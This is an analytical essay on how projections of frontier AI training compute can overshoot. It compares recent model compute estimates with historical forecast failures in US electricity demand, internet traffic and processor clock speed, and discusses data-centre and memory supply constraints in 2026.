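GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. A tenfold increase in training compute over that time is about 3.2x a year, below the trend of 4x to 5x. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5.

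Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers trained their models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in post-training, developers refine its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods, used in "reasoning models", that could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a model whose pre-training had cost $200 million and post-training $2 million would now need $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training.

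OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Its total research compute budget still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Because the final training run shrank while investment rose, a projection of the next model's size based on the company's spending would have been too high.

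Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in about eight months. After that, it could not keep growing quickly without a much larger total budget.

The prediction seems to have been right. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, the previous record holder, and close to what the old GPT pattern implied for GPT-5.

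Even with Astra, however, the training compute of the largest runs did not return to growing 5x a year. The table below projects compute forward from GPT-3 at each of the four growth rates and divides each projection by the estimated compute of the later model. Values above one are overshoots.

| Model | 3.2x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
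| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 60 |

Epoch AI recommended growth of 4x to 5x a year as a baseline in 2024, so Grok 4 and Astra are a fairer test of it than the models of 2023. Grok 4 fell between the two projections, but both were too high for Astra, by factors of two and eight. Projections that start from Gemini Ultra, one of the largest known models when Epoch AI made the recommendation, were too high by factors of about 2.5 to 4.5. From GPT-4 to Astra, the largest estimate of training compute grew about 3x a year.

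The compute estimates are uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's "confident" estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, its "likely" ones by a factor of ten, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. Growth since GPT-4 would be 4.1x a year if Astra used three times as much compute as estimated, and 2.2x if it used a third as much. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, and one of these may have been a larger training run.

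Anthropic has since given some evidence that outsiders overestimate training compute. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some had used considerably less, and the models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of capability. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 used only five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of about 1.6x a year.

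The statement does not cover every Claude model. Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. Nesov had earlier suggested about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5 in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. After the disclosure, Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5, a model of the same class, and cut the expected size of a frontier run in 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The older 2027 figure assumed a less precise number format, so the two are not strictly comparable.

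An error in the starting level of a projection carries through to every later year. Nesov's earlier post projected that the largest training runs would grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. If the starting level were four times too high and the growth rates were right, the 2031 figure would also be four times too high. The projection already assumes that growth slows from 3.9x a year to 2.2x, but assuming a slowdown does not correct an error in the starting level.

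McCandlish instead concluded from the figures that compute had become a poorer guide to the pace of AI progress, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports data consistent with this, on how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. Since early 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Training compute can therefore fall short of a projection while capabilities advance faster than before.

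In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave 5x a year as the trend in training compute for frontier language models. It fits that trend to models that ranked among the five largest at any time since 2020, so one new record changes it little. Training compute did grow roughly 4x to 5x a year from 2020 to mid-2025. Between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the record grew by less than 2x a year, but that figure comes from two uncertain estimates 14 months apart. The record also barely rose between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then grew nearly 70-fold in under three years.

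The largest known training run grew 47-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, and developers have the hardware for another such rise. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock grew 3.3x a year, and at that rate it would have grown about 65-fold over the same period. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes after Astra, about four times as many as it used to train that model.

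## Forecasts of electricity, internet traffic and processor speed

Forecasters have projected AI compute only since 2018, so nobody yet knows how accurate their projections will be after a long boom ends. Three older booms have already ended. US electricity use grew about 7% a year for decades, then slowed sharply after 1973. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built networks in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Processor clock speeds rose 20-fold between 1991 and 2001 and stalled around 2005. Projections in these fields overshot by about 40% to more than a thousandfold.

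### US electricity demand

American utilities were used to planning for demand growth of 7% a year, which doubles demand every ten years. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that promoted nuclear power, extrapolated past growth in electricity demand to show how many nuclear plants the country would need. According to *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), the commission designed its forecast to sell those plants. In the 1960s the energy analyst Starr extended a related trend, the 2.6% annual rise in the share of US energy used to generate electricity. The trend implied a share of 50% by 2000, but the actual share reached 33%.

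Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973. Energy prices rose, the economy slowed, and electricity sales grew only about 2.3% a year over the next decade. A forecaster who in 1973 projected another ten years of 7% annual growth would have overestimated 1983 sales by 57%.

Most forecasters expected a much smaller change. Some thought 7% growth would resume after a one-time drop, and others thought growth might fall as far as 5%. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an association of utilities, published ten-year forecasts every year from 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that these forecasts had been too high and that NERC had lowered the projected growth rate each year. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan. The growth rates below come from the National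 Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Year of forecast | Projected growth a year | Projected rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1987 | 2.1% | 23% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |

Utilities forecast in 1977 that electricity sales would rise 74% by 1987, but sales rose only about 26%. The forecast of total sales was therefore 38% too high, and a company that built for it would have added nearly three times as much new capacity as its customers needed.

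A moderate error in forecasting demand could make many planned power plants unnecessary. Utilities had to order large plants years before they needed them, and they had ordered nuclear plants expecting them to become cheaper, but costs did not fall as predicted. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, and new orders had stopped by the 1980s. Forecast errors were only one cause, as many utilities also had trouble raising money in 1974 and others struggled to obtain sites and licences. Analysts in the 1970s were already arguing about how many of the cutbacks were due to lower demand.

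NERC's ten-year forecast did not fall to 2.5% a year until 1984, eleven years after the embargo. Until then, NERC lowered the rate by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year, a clear case of assumption drag. NERC added up the forecasts of its member utilities, which also built the plants, instead of producing an independent one. The gap between forecast and actual growth was especially wide in parts of the country. According to the National Academies, summer peak demand around Illinois and Wisconsin grew by only 0.7% a year between 1979 and 1983, while the 1979 national forecast had assumed 4.7%.

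National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* examined the forecasts of 1974–1983 and suggested two reasons for the error. The economy grew more slowly than the utilities expected, and the utilities either thought high electricity prices would be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them. Craig and colleagues describe a forecast that favours the explanation that the response to prices was underestimated. In 1979 the economist Dale Jorgenson and a co-author projected total US energy use in 2000. The oil and electricity prices they assumed were about right, but their figure for energy use was more than 60% too high. Models of this type gave the right answer only if the modeller entered prices several times higher than the real ones.

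Craig and colleagues compared several such forecasts with the 103 exajoules (EJ) of energy that the country used in 2000. The forecasts cover all energy use, including fuel for cars and heating.

| Forecast for 2000 | Projected use | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 EJ | 1.4 |
| Dupree and West, before the 1973 embargo | 201 EJ | 2.0 |
| Dupree, 1975 | 172 EJ | 1.7 |
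| Jorgenson and co-author, 1979 | 168 EJ | 1.6 |

Dupree and West had assumed growth of 3.6% a year, about the same as in the previous two decades. Errors in a chain of such assumptions multiply. Half of Dupree and West's total, in line with Starr's trend, gives about 100 EJ for electricity generation in 2000, roughly three times the actual amount.

In its 1963 forecast, Resources for the Future, a research organisation, underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s. These errors had cancelled out by 1980, so the forecast would have looked accurate that year, but by 2000 it was 37% too high. Checking a long-range forecast in a single year can therefore make it look better or worse than it was.

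Some analysts did foresee slower growth in electricity demand. In the 1960s, households in California's Sacramento Valley began installing air conditioners, and by the late 1970s nearly all of them had one. The California Energy Commission based its forecast on what each group of customers used electricity for. It reasoned that demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as before, and correctly predicted that the state's electricity growth would slow. A study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that more elaborate econometric models, which relate demand to variables such as income and price, did no better than extrapolation and judgement.

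Utilities later underestimated demand. When demand revived in the second half of 1983, they attributed this to the weather and lowered their forecasts again. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a 1984 article, warned that falling electricity prices might be the real cause and that utilities could end up with too little capacity. Demand ran slightly above forecast in most years from 1987 to 1990. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) pointed out that many utilities now had an incentive to forecast low, because low forecasts eased pressure from regulators to commit to large plants the utilities might not need.

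### Internet traffic and optical fibre

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implies 12.5-fold growth in a year. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) links the claim to O'Dell and Sidgmore of UUNet and to UUNet's owner, WorldCom. UUNet ran the world's largest internet backbone. Others spoke of traffic doubling every three or four months, which is 8-fold to 16-fold growth a year. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

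Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated how much traffic US backbones, the main long-distance links, actually carried. Their figures are for December of each year, in terabytes (TB) a month. The last column projects traffic from their 1996 estimate at the claimed growth rate.

| Year | Estimated traffic | Growth a year since previous row | Traffic if doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
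|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | | |
| 1994 | 16 | 2x | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 10x | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.8–2.3x | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2x | 37 million |

The claim about internet traffic growth had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, but growth had returned to about 2x a year by 1997. A projection based on the claim would have been between 1,100 and 1,900 times too high by the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" loosely, for anything from 1.7x to 2.5x, because the data were poor.

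Utilities knew how fast electricity demand had been growing but failed to anticipate a change. Telecommunications executives in 1999 were wrong about the current growth rate of internet traffic and were projecting from a rate that had ended more than two years earlier. A forecaster who measured traffic correctly and projected that it would double every year from 1996 would have arrived at 24,000 TB a month for 2000, within the range of Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates.

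The same method would have failed from an earlier starting point. Doubling 1994 traffic every year gives about 1,000 TB a month in 2000, which is about 20 to 35 times too low. Traffic grew at about the same rate before and after the surge of 1995–1996, but the surge permanently raised its level. A forecaster can therefore be right about the long-run growth rate and still make a large error because of one jump.

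Simple arithmetic refuted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, calculated that doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Even if there were 500 million internet users, each would have needed to receive about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most people connected through modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

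The claim lasted partly because few people could check it. The National Science Foundation had paid for the main US backbone until the end of 1994 and published careful measurements. Most of the private companies that replaced it did not release their figures, and CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, said in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995. In a reply to Odlyzko's questions, a network engineer recalled that traffic on the largest backbones had doubled every 9 to 14 months. The engineer had thought the higher numbers were a bit high but remembered "mostly shrugging at it at the time".

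Operators could also mistake a busy new link for limitless demand. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link in May 1998, it announced that afternoon usage had quickly risen almost to the new maximum. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily totals that traffic had risen by less than a third. On most working days it filled only about 35% of the new capacity.

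The claim that internet traffic doubled every three or four months, which had been true for two years, gave investors a reason to pay for more fibre. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it as proof that the US supply of fibre could not meet demand within a few years. Telecommunications shares crashed that year when, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, investors realised that existing and planned capacity greatly exceeded traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko had reported the slower growth in 1998, but several consulting firms and banks reached similar estimates only around 2000, so the industry took three to four years to abandon the faster rate.

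Internet traffic kept growing after the crash. Coffman and Odlyzko thought it could continue to double every year until 2010, in which case supply and demand would roughly balance within a few years. That projection was also somewhat too high, since growth had fallen to perhaps 50–60% a year by 2008.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed, measured in gigahertz (GHz), is how many billion steps it takes each second. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), a lecture by an Intel engineer, gives speeds of 0.1 GHz for 1991, 0.4 GHz for 1997, 2 GHz for 2001 and 3.8 GHz for 2005. Speeds therefore grew about 50% a year from 1997 to 2001 and about 17% a year from 2001 to 2005. In 2010, Intel's processors still ran at less than 4 GHz.

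In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior executive at Intel, predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger 2001) that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010. He had reason to predict a large increase, because Intel's 1989 forecast, which extended the trend and had looked reckless, had turned out to be too low. It gave 0.25 GHz for 2000, and by 2001 the company was selling processors eight times as fast.

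Chipmakers also had a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which more than 800 people helped write in 2001. Its 1999 edition projected 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). That was only 9% above the 3.8 GHz that Intel had reached in 2005. Later editions were much more optimistic. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the 2001 edition's projection for 2005 as 5.2 GHz, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) shows clock speed rising to 73 GHz by 2020. The table compares projections for 2010 with Intel's 3.8 GHz, which the company had hardly improved on by then.

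| Projection | Growth a year to 2010 | Clock speed in 2010 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 29–35% | 20–30 GHz | 5–8 |
| ITRS, 2001 edition | 24% | 11.5 GHz | 3 |
| ITRS, 2005 edition | 24% | 15.1 GHz | 4 |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | 8% | 5.9 GHz | 1.5 |

Of the two editions that assumed 24%, the 2005 edition has the larger error because it started too high. It gave 5.2 GHz for 2005, when Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz. Clock speeds had already begun to stall, yet in *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), a member of the roadmap committee described the new proposal as "significantly more aggressive" on several measures.

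#### The heat limit

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster processors produced more heat than computers could remove at a reasonable cost. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuits store for each volt. In each new generation of manufacturing, engineers shrank the parts of a chip to about 0.7 times their previous length and width, so twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Together, those transistors had about 1.4 times the capacitance of the ones they replaced. If voltage also fell to 0.7 times its old value and the clock ran 1.4 times as fast, power stayed almost the same, because 1.4 × 0.7² × 1.4 is about 0.96.

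Chipmakers departed from this pattern in both respects. They doubled clock speed with each generation by also splitting the work into shorter steps, and they could no longer reduce the voltage as much, partly because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when off. Kahng puts the new voltage at 0.85 times the old. Power then doubles with each generation, since 1.4 × 0.85² × 2 is about 2.

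In the same paper where he predicted 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger also projected power use if the trends continued, and called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application". He recommended putting several processors on one chip, which Intel and others later did. *Why CPU Frequency Stalled* (Ross, 2008) explains that higher clock speeds were no longer worth the power and heat.

The 2001 roadmap also projected a slowdown, with clock frequency doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Kahng, who led the roadmap's design group, wrote that frequency could not keep doubling with every generation. Other researchers had calculated in 2000 that growth would soon have to fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%. These forecasts were right that growth would slow, but all of them were still too high because it almost stopped.

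ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) lowered the projected growth rate of clock speeds to 8%, about two years after they had stalled, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. It still projected 12.4 GHz for 2020, when the fastest desktop processors reached a little over 5 GHz. The roadmap lowered the growth rate again in 2011, to 4%.

Whether the roadmap was a forecast is debatable. Its purpose was to tell suppliers what the industry would need, and Kahng lists "requirement" and "prediction" as a tension within it. But others used its targets as predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil took the 2001–2016 values in his chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot* from the roadmap's 2002 update.

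#### Transistor counts

Gelsinger also predicted that a processor would have a billion transistors by 2010. Intel passed that number five years early, with a 1.7-billion-transistor chip in 2005. He had therefore overestimated clock speed at least fivefold but underestimated how quickly transistor counts would grow.

Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for years, and many people treated either one as a measure of progress in computing. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising, engineers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. AI chips are an extreme example: Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors but runs at about 2 GHz, a clock speed that an Intel processor had reached by 2001. A 2001 projection of AI hardware's clock speed would have been far too high, although the computing capacity of such chips has grown enormously. Similarly, one measure of AI compute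 could stall while the others kept growing.

### Comparison with AI compute

A similar slowdown would cause a far larger forecast error for AI compute than for electricity use, because compute grows much faster. When growth in electricity use fell from 7% to 2.3% a year, its logarithmic growth rate fell by two-thirds. The same proportional fall would take growth in training compute from 5x to 1.7x a year. A constant-rate projection would then be more than 70 times too high after four years, compared with 57% too high after ten years for electricity.

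#### Demand, finance and physics

Growth in electricity use slowed because customers used less than utilities expected, and a shortage of money then made it harder to finish the plants. Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips would have produced too much heat, and no amount of spending could have restored the old trend. Internet traffic kept doubling every year throughout the crash, and only the willingness to finance new capacity collapsed.

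A physical limit on single chips would constrain AI compute less than it constrained clock speed, because developers can add more chips. Physical limits could still stop price-performance from improving. If that happened while spending kept rising at its previous rate, training compute would grow about 3.4x a year instead of 5x, and a projection that assumed 5x would be about five times too high after four years. The error would be far larger if spending stopped rising while price-performance kept improving. The main risk for AI is therefore that buyers or lenders decide to spend less, and the electricity and fibre cases are closer to that risk than the clock-speed case is.

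The electricity and fibre cases also suggest that customers and investors can change their decisions at very different speeds. Electricity customers replaced appliances and machines over many years, while investors in fibre changed their minds within months. Companies that borrow to build AI data centres are more exposed to a rapid change like the one in fibre than those that pay from their own profits.

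#### Forecasts that drive investment

In all three cases, companies invested because of the forecasts. Utilities ordered power plants, network companies laid fibre, and chipmakers and their suppliers used the roadmap to coordinate research. The people who made or repeated a forecast often stood to gain from it. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to promote reactors, and a shortage of fibre would have made Level 3 very profitable.

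However, electricity demand and internet traffic measure use, while AI compute measures what companies have built. Optimism can lead companies to install more equipment without increasing the amount of data customers send. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Odlyzko describes capacity growing faster than traffic as a general pattern. At least until funding ran out, the exaggerated claims about traffic would therefore have given a more accurate projection of fibre capacity than of traffic itself.

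A projection of AI compute may likewise stay accurate for years because investors believe it, but that accuracy is little evidence that customers will pay for what companies have built. Measures of use, such as revenue and the number of tokens that models serve, give an earlier warning of weak demand. This evidence is stronger for AI now than it was for fibre in 2000. Demand for AI still exceeds supply, whereas transatlantic capacity was getting much cheaper and networks were using less of it.

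Outsiders can measure AI compute better than they could measure internet traffic, because chip sales and satellite images show much of what companies have built. Training compute is harder to check, so claims about the largest training runs could keep circulating for some time after they stop being true, as the claim about internet traffic did.

#### How long the assets last

After companies have built too much, they buy little until demand catches up. If existing capacity is s times what customers need, and demand grows by a factor of d each year,

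years to use up the surplus = log s / log d

If utilities had built everything that the 1977 forecast called for, they would have had 38% more capacity than they needed in 1987. With demand growing 2.3% a year, it would have taken another 14 years to catch up. This estimate leaves out equipment that wears out in the meantime, but power plants run for decades, so most of the surplus would still have been there. Cancelling plants was often cheaper than finishing them.

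Fibre also lasts a long time, but demand for it grew much faster. Traffic that doubles every year fills a tenfold surplus in a little over three years. Network companies were still selling undersea cable capacity on 25-year contracts. Odlyzko pointed out that a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, so the original link would soon not be worth the trouble of keeping.

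AI chips lose their value sooner than power plants or fiber-optic cables. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year, a dollar buys nearly five times as much computing capacity after four years. Demand could also absorb a surplus quickly. If demand tripled every year, a supply of chips twice as large as customers needed would be fully used within eight months, and a pause in buying would cause only a brief error in a long-range projection. But a surplus is most likely to appear when demand has just slowed. If demand grew 30% a year, the same surplus would last more than two and a half years, and the chips would be well out of date by then.

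When utilities stopped ordering power plants, the old ones kept running and total capacity held steady. AI chips have shorter useful lives. If companies stopped buying new chips for several years, they would gradually switch off old ones that cost too much to run, and the compute stock could shrink. The buildings and power connections would last longer, so companies could install new chips quickly once they wanted to spend again.

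### How the cases were chosen

These three cases are famous because fast growth slowed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this selection problem. Solar power would give the opposite impression, because forecasters who expected a plateau were wrong for two decades.

The sources for the three cases also describe trends that held, though few people write about forecasts that correctly extended such trends. Transistor counts on Intel's leading processors doubled every 1.96 years for three decades, according to Gelsinger. The number of telephone calls in the United States grew 5.6% a year for a century.

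Correct forecasts of a slowdown are also forgotten, because they don't lead anyone to build too many networks. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. At that rate, the country would have had 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters in 1970 instead projected growth of 25–30% a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko found that growth of about 30% seems to have lasted through the 1970s, the 1980s and most of the 1990s.

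Even for electricity alone, how accurate extrapolation looks depends on which years are counted. Electricity use grew about 7% a year for decades before 1973, so ten-year projections at that rate were roughly right for most of that period. Projections made from 1964 onwards extended past the 1973 oil embargo and were increasingly too high. NERC's forecasts from 1974 to the early 1980s add little further evidence about how often trends break, because they all missed the same change.

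A better estimate would start from a list of every industry that was growing very quickly in a given year, whatever happened next, and follow each one for the same length of time. Farmer and Lafond did something similar for technology costs, but nobody seems to have done it for investment booms. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, complained that forecasters rarely look back at old forecasts. Without such a list, the three cases are more useful for showing how an error grows and how long people take to correct it than for judging how likely it is.

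## How a change in investment or chip supply becomes a forecast error

Money takes several slow steps to become computing power. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue and borrow against what they expect to earn. They and the cloud companies that serve them spend the money on chips and on building or leasing data centres. Factories make the chips and memory, builders finish the sites and connect the power, and the new chips add to the world's compute stock. Developers then train their next large model on part of that stock. If customers spend less or lenders lend less today, the stock and the largest training runs may still grow as projected for a year or more.

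### Where delays hide a slowdown

In October 2026 builders had more data centres under way than ever before, and customers had signed almost $1 trillion of non-cancellable leases that year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), of the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that the world would add more than 50 GW of capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. Forty campuses, most of them over half finished, accounted for more than 24 GW of this. These half-finished buildings are better evidence than the investor Brad Gerstner's hunch that only about 25 GW would get built in 2027.

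Those buildings reflect decisions from earlier years. A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). If developers had stopped planning new sites in October 2026, most of the 2027 capacity would still have opened, so a projection for that year would have looked accurate. The error would have appeared in 2028 or later. Less than four weeks after its data-centre forecast, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2028 spending on AI chips by more than a quarter. Both forecasts can be right because they cover different years.

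Official schedules can also leave out a delay. In June 2026 Oracle told investors it would hand over a large New Mexico site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had read the permit filings and expected no power there until 2029. The site depended on a new gas pipeline, but the state had refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators had opened a full review. The project had funding and a customer, so a forecaster who checked only those would have missed the delay.

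Epoch AI's figures for the world's stock of AI chips include chips that do not yet have a building or a power connection. If sites open late, the counted stock keeps growing while the compute that developers can use falls behind.

A slowdown in investment or chip supply affects training runs last, and developers can delay the effect further by moving installed chips to their largest run. A smaller run can also be a false sign of a slowdown, as GPT-5 was.

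### Purchases and the stock

The compute stock can fall far behind a projection even if annual chip purchases never drop. Suppose companies add 1, 2 and 4 units of computing capacity in three successive years, bringing the stock to 7. They then add 4 units every year, while a forecaster assumes that annual additions will keep doubling.

| Year | Actual purchases | Actual stock | Projected purchases | Projected stock | Overshoot in stock |
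|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 31 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 19 | 32 | 63 | 3.3 |

The projection of yearly purchases is already twice the actual figure in year 4 and eight times too high by year 6. The stock shows a smaller error because it still contains everything that companies bought during the boom. Its growth slows gradually, according to

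growth factor of the stock = 1 + purchases in the year / stock at the start of the year

In the example, the stock grows 2.3x in year 3, then 1.6x, 1.4x and 1.3x. A forecaster who looked only at the stock in year 4 would see it grow 57% and might conclude that the boom was only slowing, even though purchases had stopped growing.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that this stock had tripled over the year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If sales had then stayed at that level, the stock would have reached 33 million at the end of 2026 and 60 million at the end of 2028. A projection that the stock would keep tripling each year gives 540 million for the end of 2028, nine times as much.

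If sales had instead halved in 2026 and stayed there, the stock would still have doubled to 40 million by the end of 2028, and the same projection would have been 13.5 times too high. Most of the overshoot therefore comes from purchases no longer growing, and a fall in purchases adds comparatively little. These figures don't account for old chips that companies switch off.

### Shortages and withdrawn money

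Compute growth can slow because factories cannot make enough chips or because buyers cannot pay for them. Either makes a constant-rate projection too high, but a chip shortage pushes prices up, while a drop in buyers' spending pushes them down.

Suppose buyers spent $100 billion on 100 units of compute last year. This year they want many more, but factories can make only 120, and competition between buyers raises the price by a quarter. Spending rises 50% to $150 billion, while compute purchases rise only 20%. A forecast that assumed compute purchases would grow as fast as spending would be 25% too high.

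Now suppose that lenders withdraw and buyers can spend only $100 billion again, the same as last year. Chipmakers cut their prices by a fifth to keep their factories busy, so the money buys 125 units of compute. That is 25% more than last year, and more than buyers could get in the shortage. A forecast that assumed flat spending meant flat compute purchases would be 20% too low.

#### The memory shortage of 2026

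AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. In an October 2026 discussion with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said that HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory (李, *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*). Each AI chip therefore takes a lot of factory space away from memory for phones and computers. Gross margins in the memory industry had reportedly reached 88–90%.

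Manufacturers could not quickly make more memory in response to high prices because they were short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. Rasgon thought the market for chipmaking equipment could reach about $155 billion in 2026, up from the $120 billion expected in January, if companies fitted more machines into existing factories. New cleanrooms would start to open in 2027, with most opening in 2028 and 2029. Patel named substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system, as another tight constraint, because the Japanese companies that supply them were expanding cautiously. Companies could get around a power shortage more easily, by installing gas turbines or fuel cells on site.

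The cost of a 1 GW AI data centre rose from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion. A budget of $600 billion would have paid for 15 GW at the old cost but pays for less than 10 GW now. Newer chips do more work per watt, so this comparison overstates the rise in the price of compute. Still, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), Patel estimated in March that memory would account for 30% of the largest technology companies' capital expenditure that year. If that estimate and the reported margins are both roughly right, more than a quarter of that expenditure went to memory makers' gross profit.

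#### Delayed and cancelled purchases

A shortage mainly delays purchases, since buyers still want the chips. If a quantity grows by a factor of a each year and everything then slips by d years, a projection that ignores the delay is too high by

overshoot = aᵈ

The compute stock has been growing 3.3x a year. If a chip shortage delayed that growth by six months, a projection would be 1.8 times too high, and it would stay that far off in every later year unless factories caught up. If a lack of money instead slowed growth to 2x a year, the projection would be 1.65 times too high after one year and 7.4 times too high after four. A chip shortage can therefore cause a larger error than an investment slowdown in a one-year forecast but a much smaller one in a forecast for 2030, provided that factories return to the old growth rate. Memory makers may not do so before 2028.

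A shortage can also make money scarce, since buyers have to borrow more for the same capacity. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) explain that the largest technology companies had mostly paid for AI data centres out of their own cash flow, until Oracle, Meta and then Google turned to debt. They expected more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029. Patel estimated that other companies were doing nearly half of all construction. Few of them have much money of their own, and lenders usually want a long-term contract with one of the big cloud companies first.

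By October lenders were becoming reluctant to lend. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described their "fear and exasperation" as noticeably increasing. Patel and Rasgon's discussion took place eight days later, so developers were short of both memory and money at the same time.

### SemiAnalysis's cuts of November 2026

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, one of the most detailed forecasts of AI chip supply, covers more than 85 chips from 22 companies. It counts each chip twice, once from factories' orders for wafers, packaging and memory, and once from actual shipments. Analysts reconcile the two counts, and a gap between them shows where a shortage is developing.

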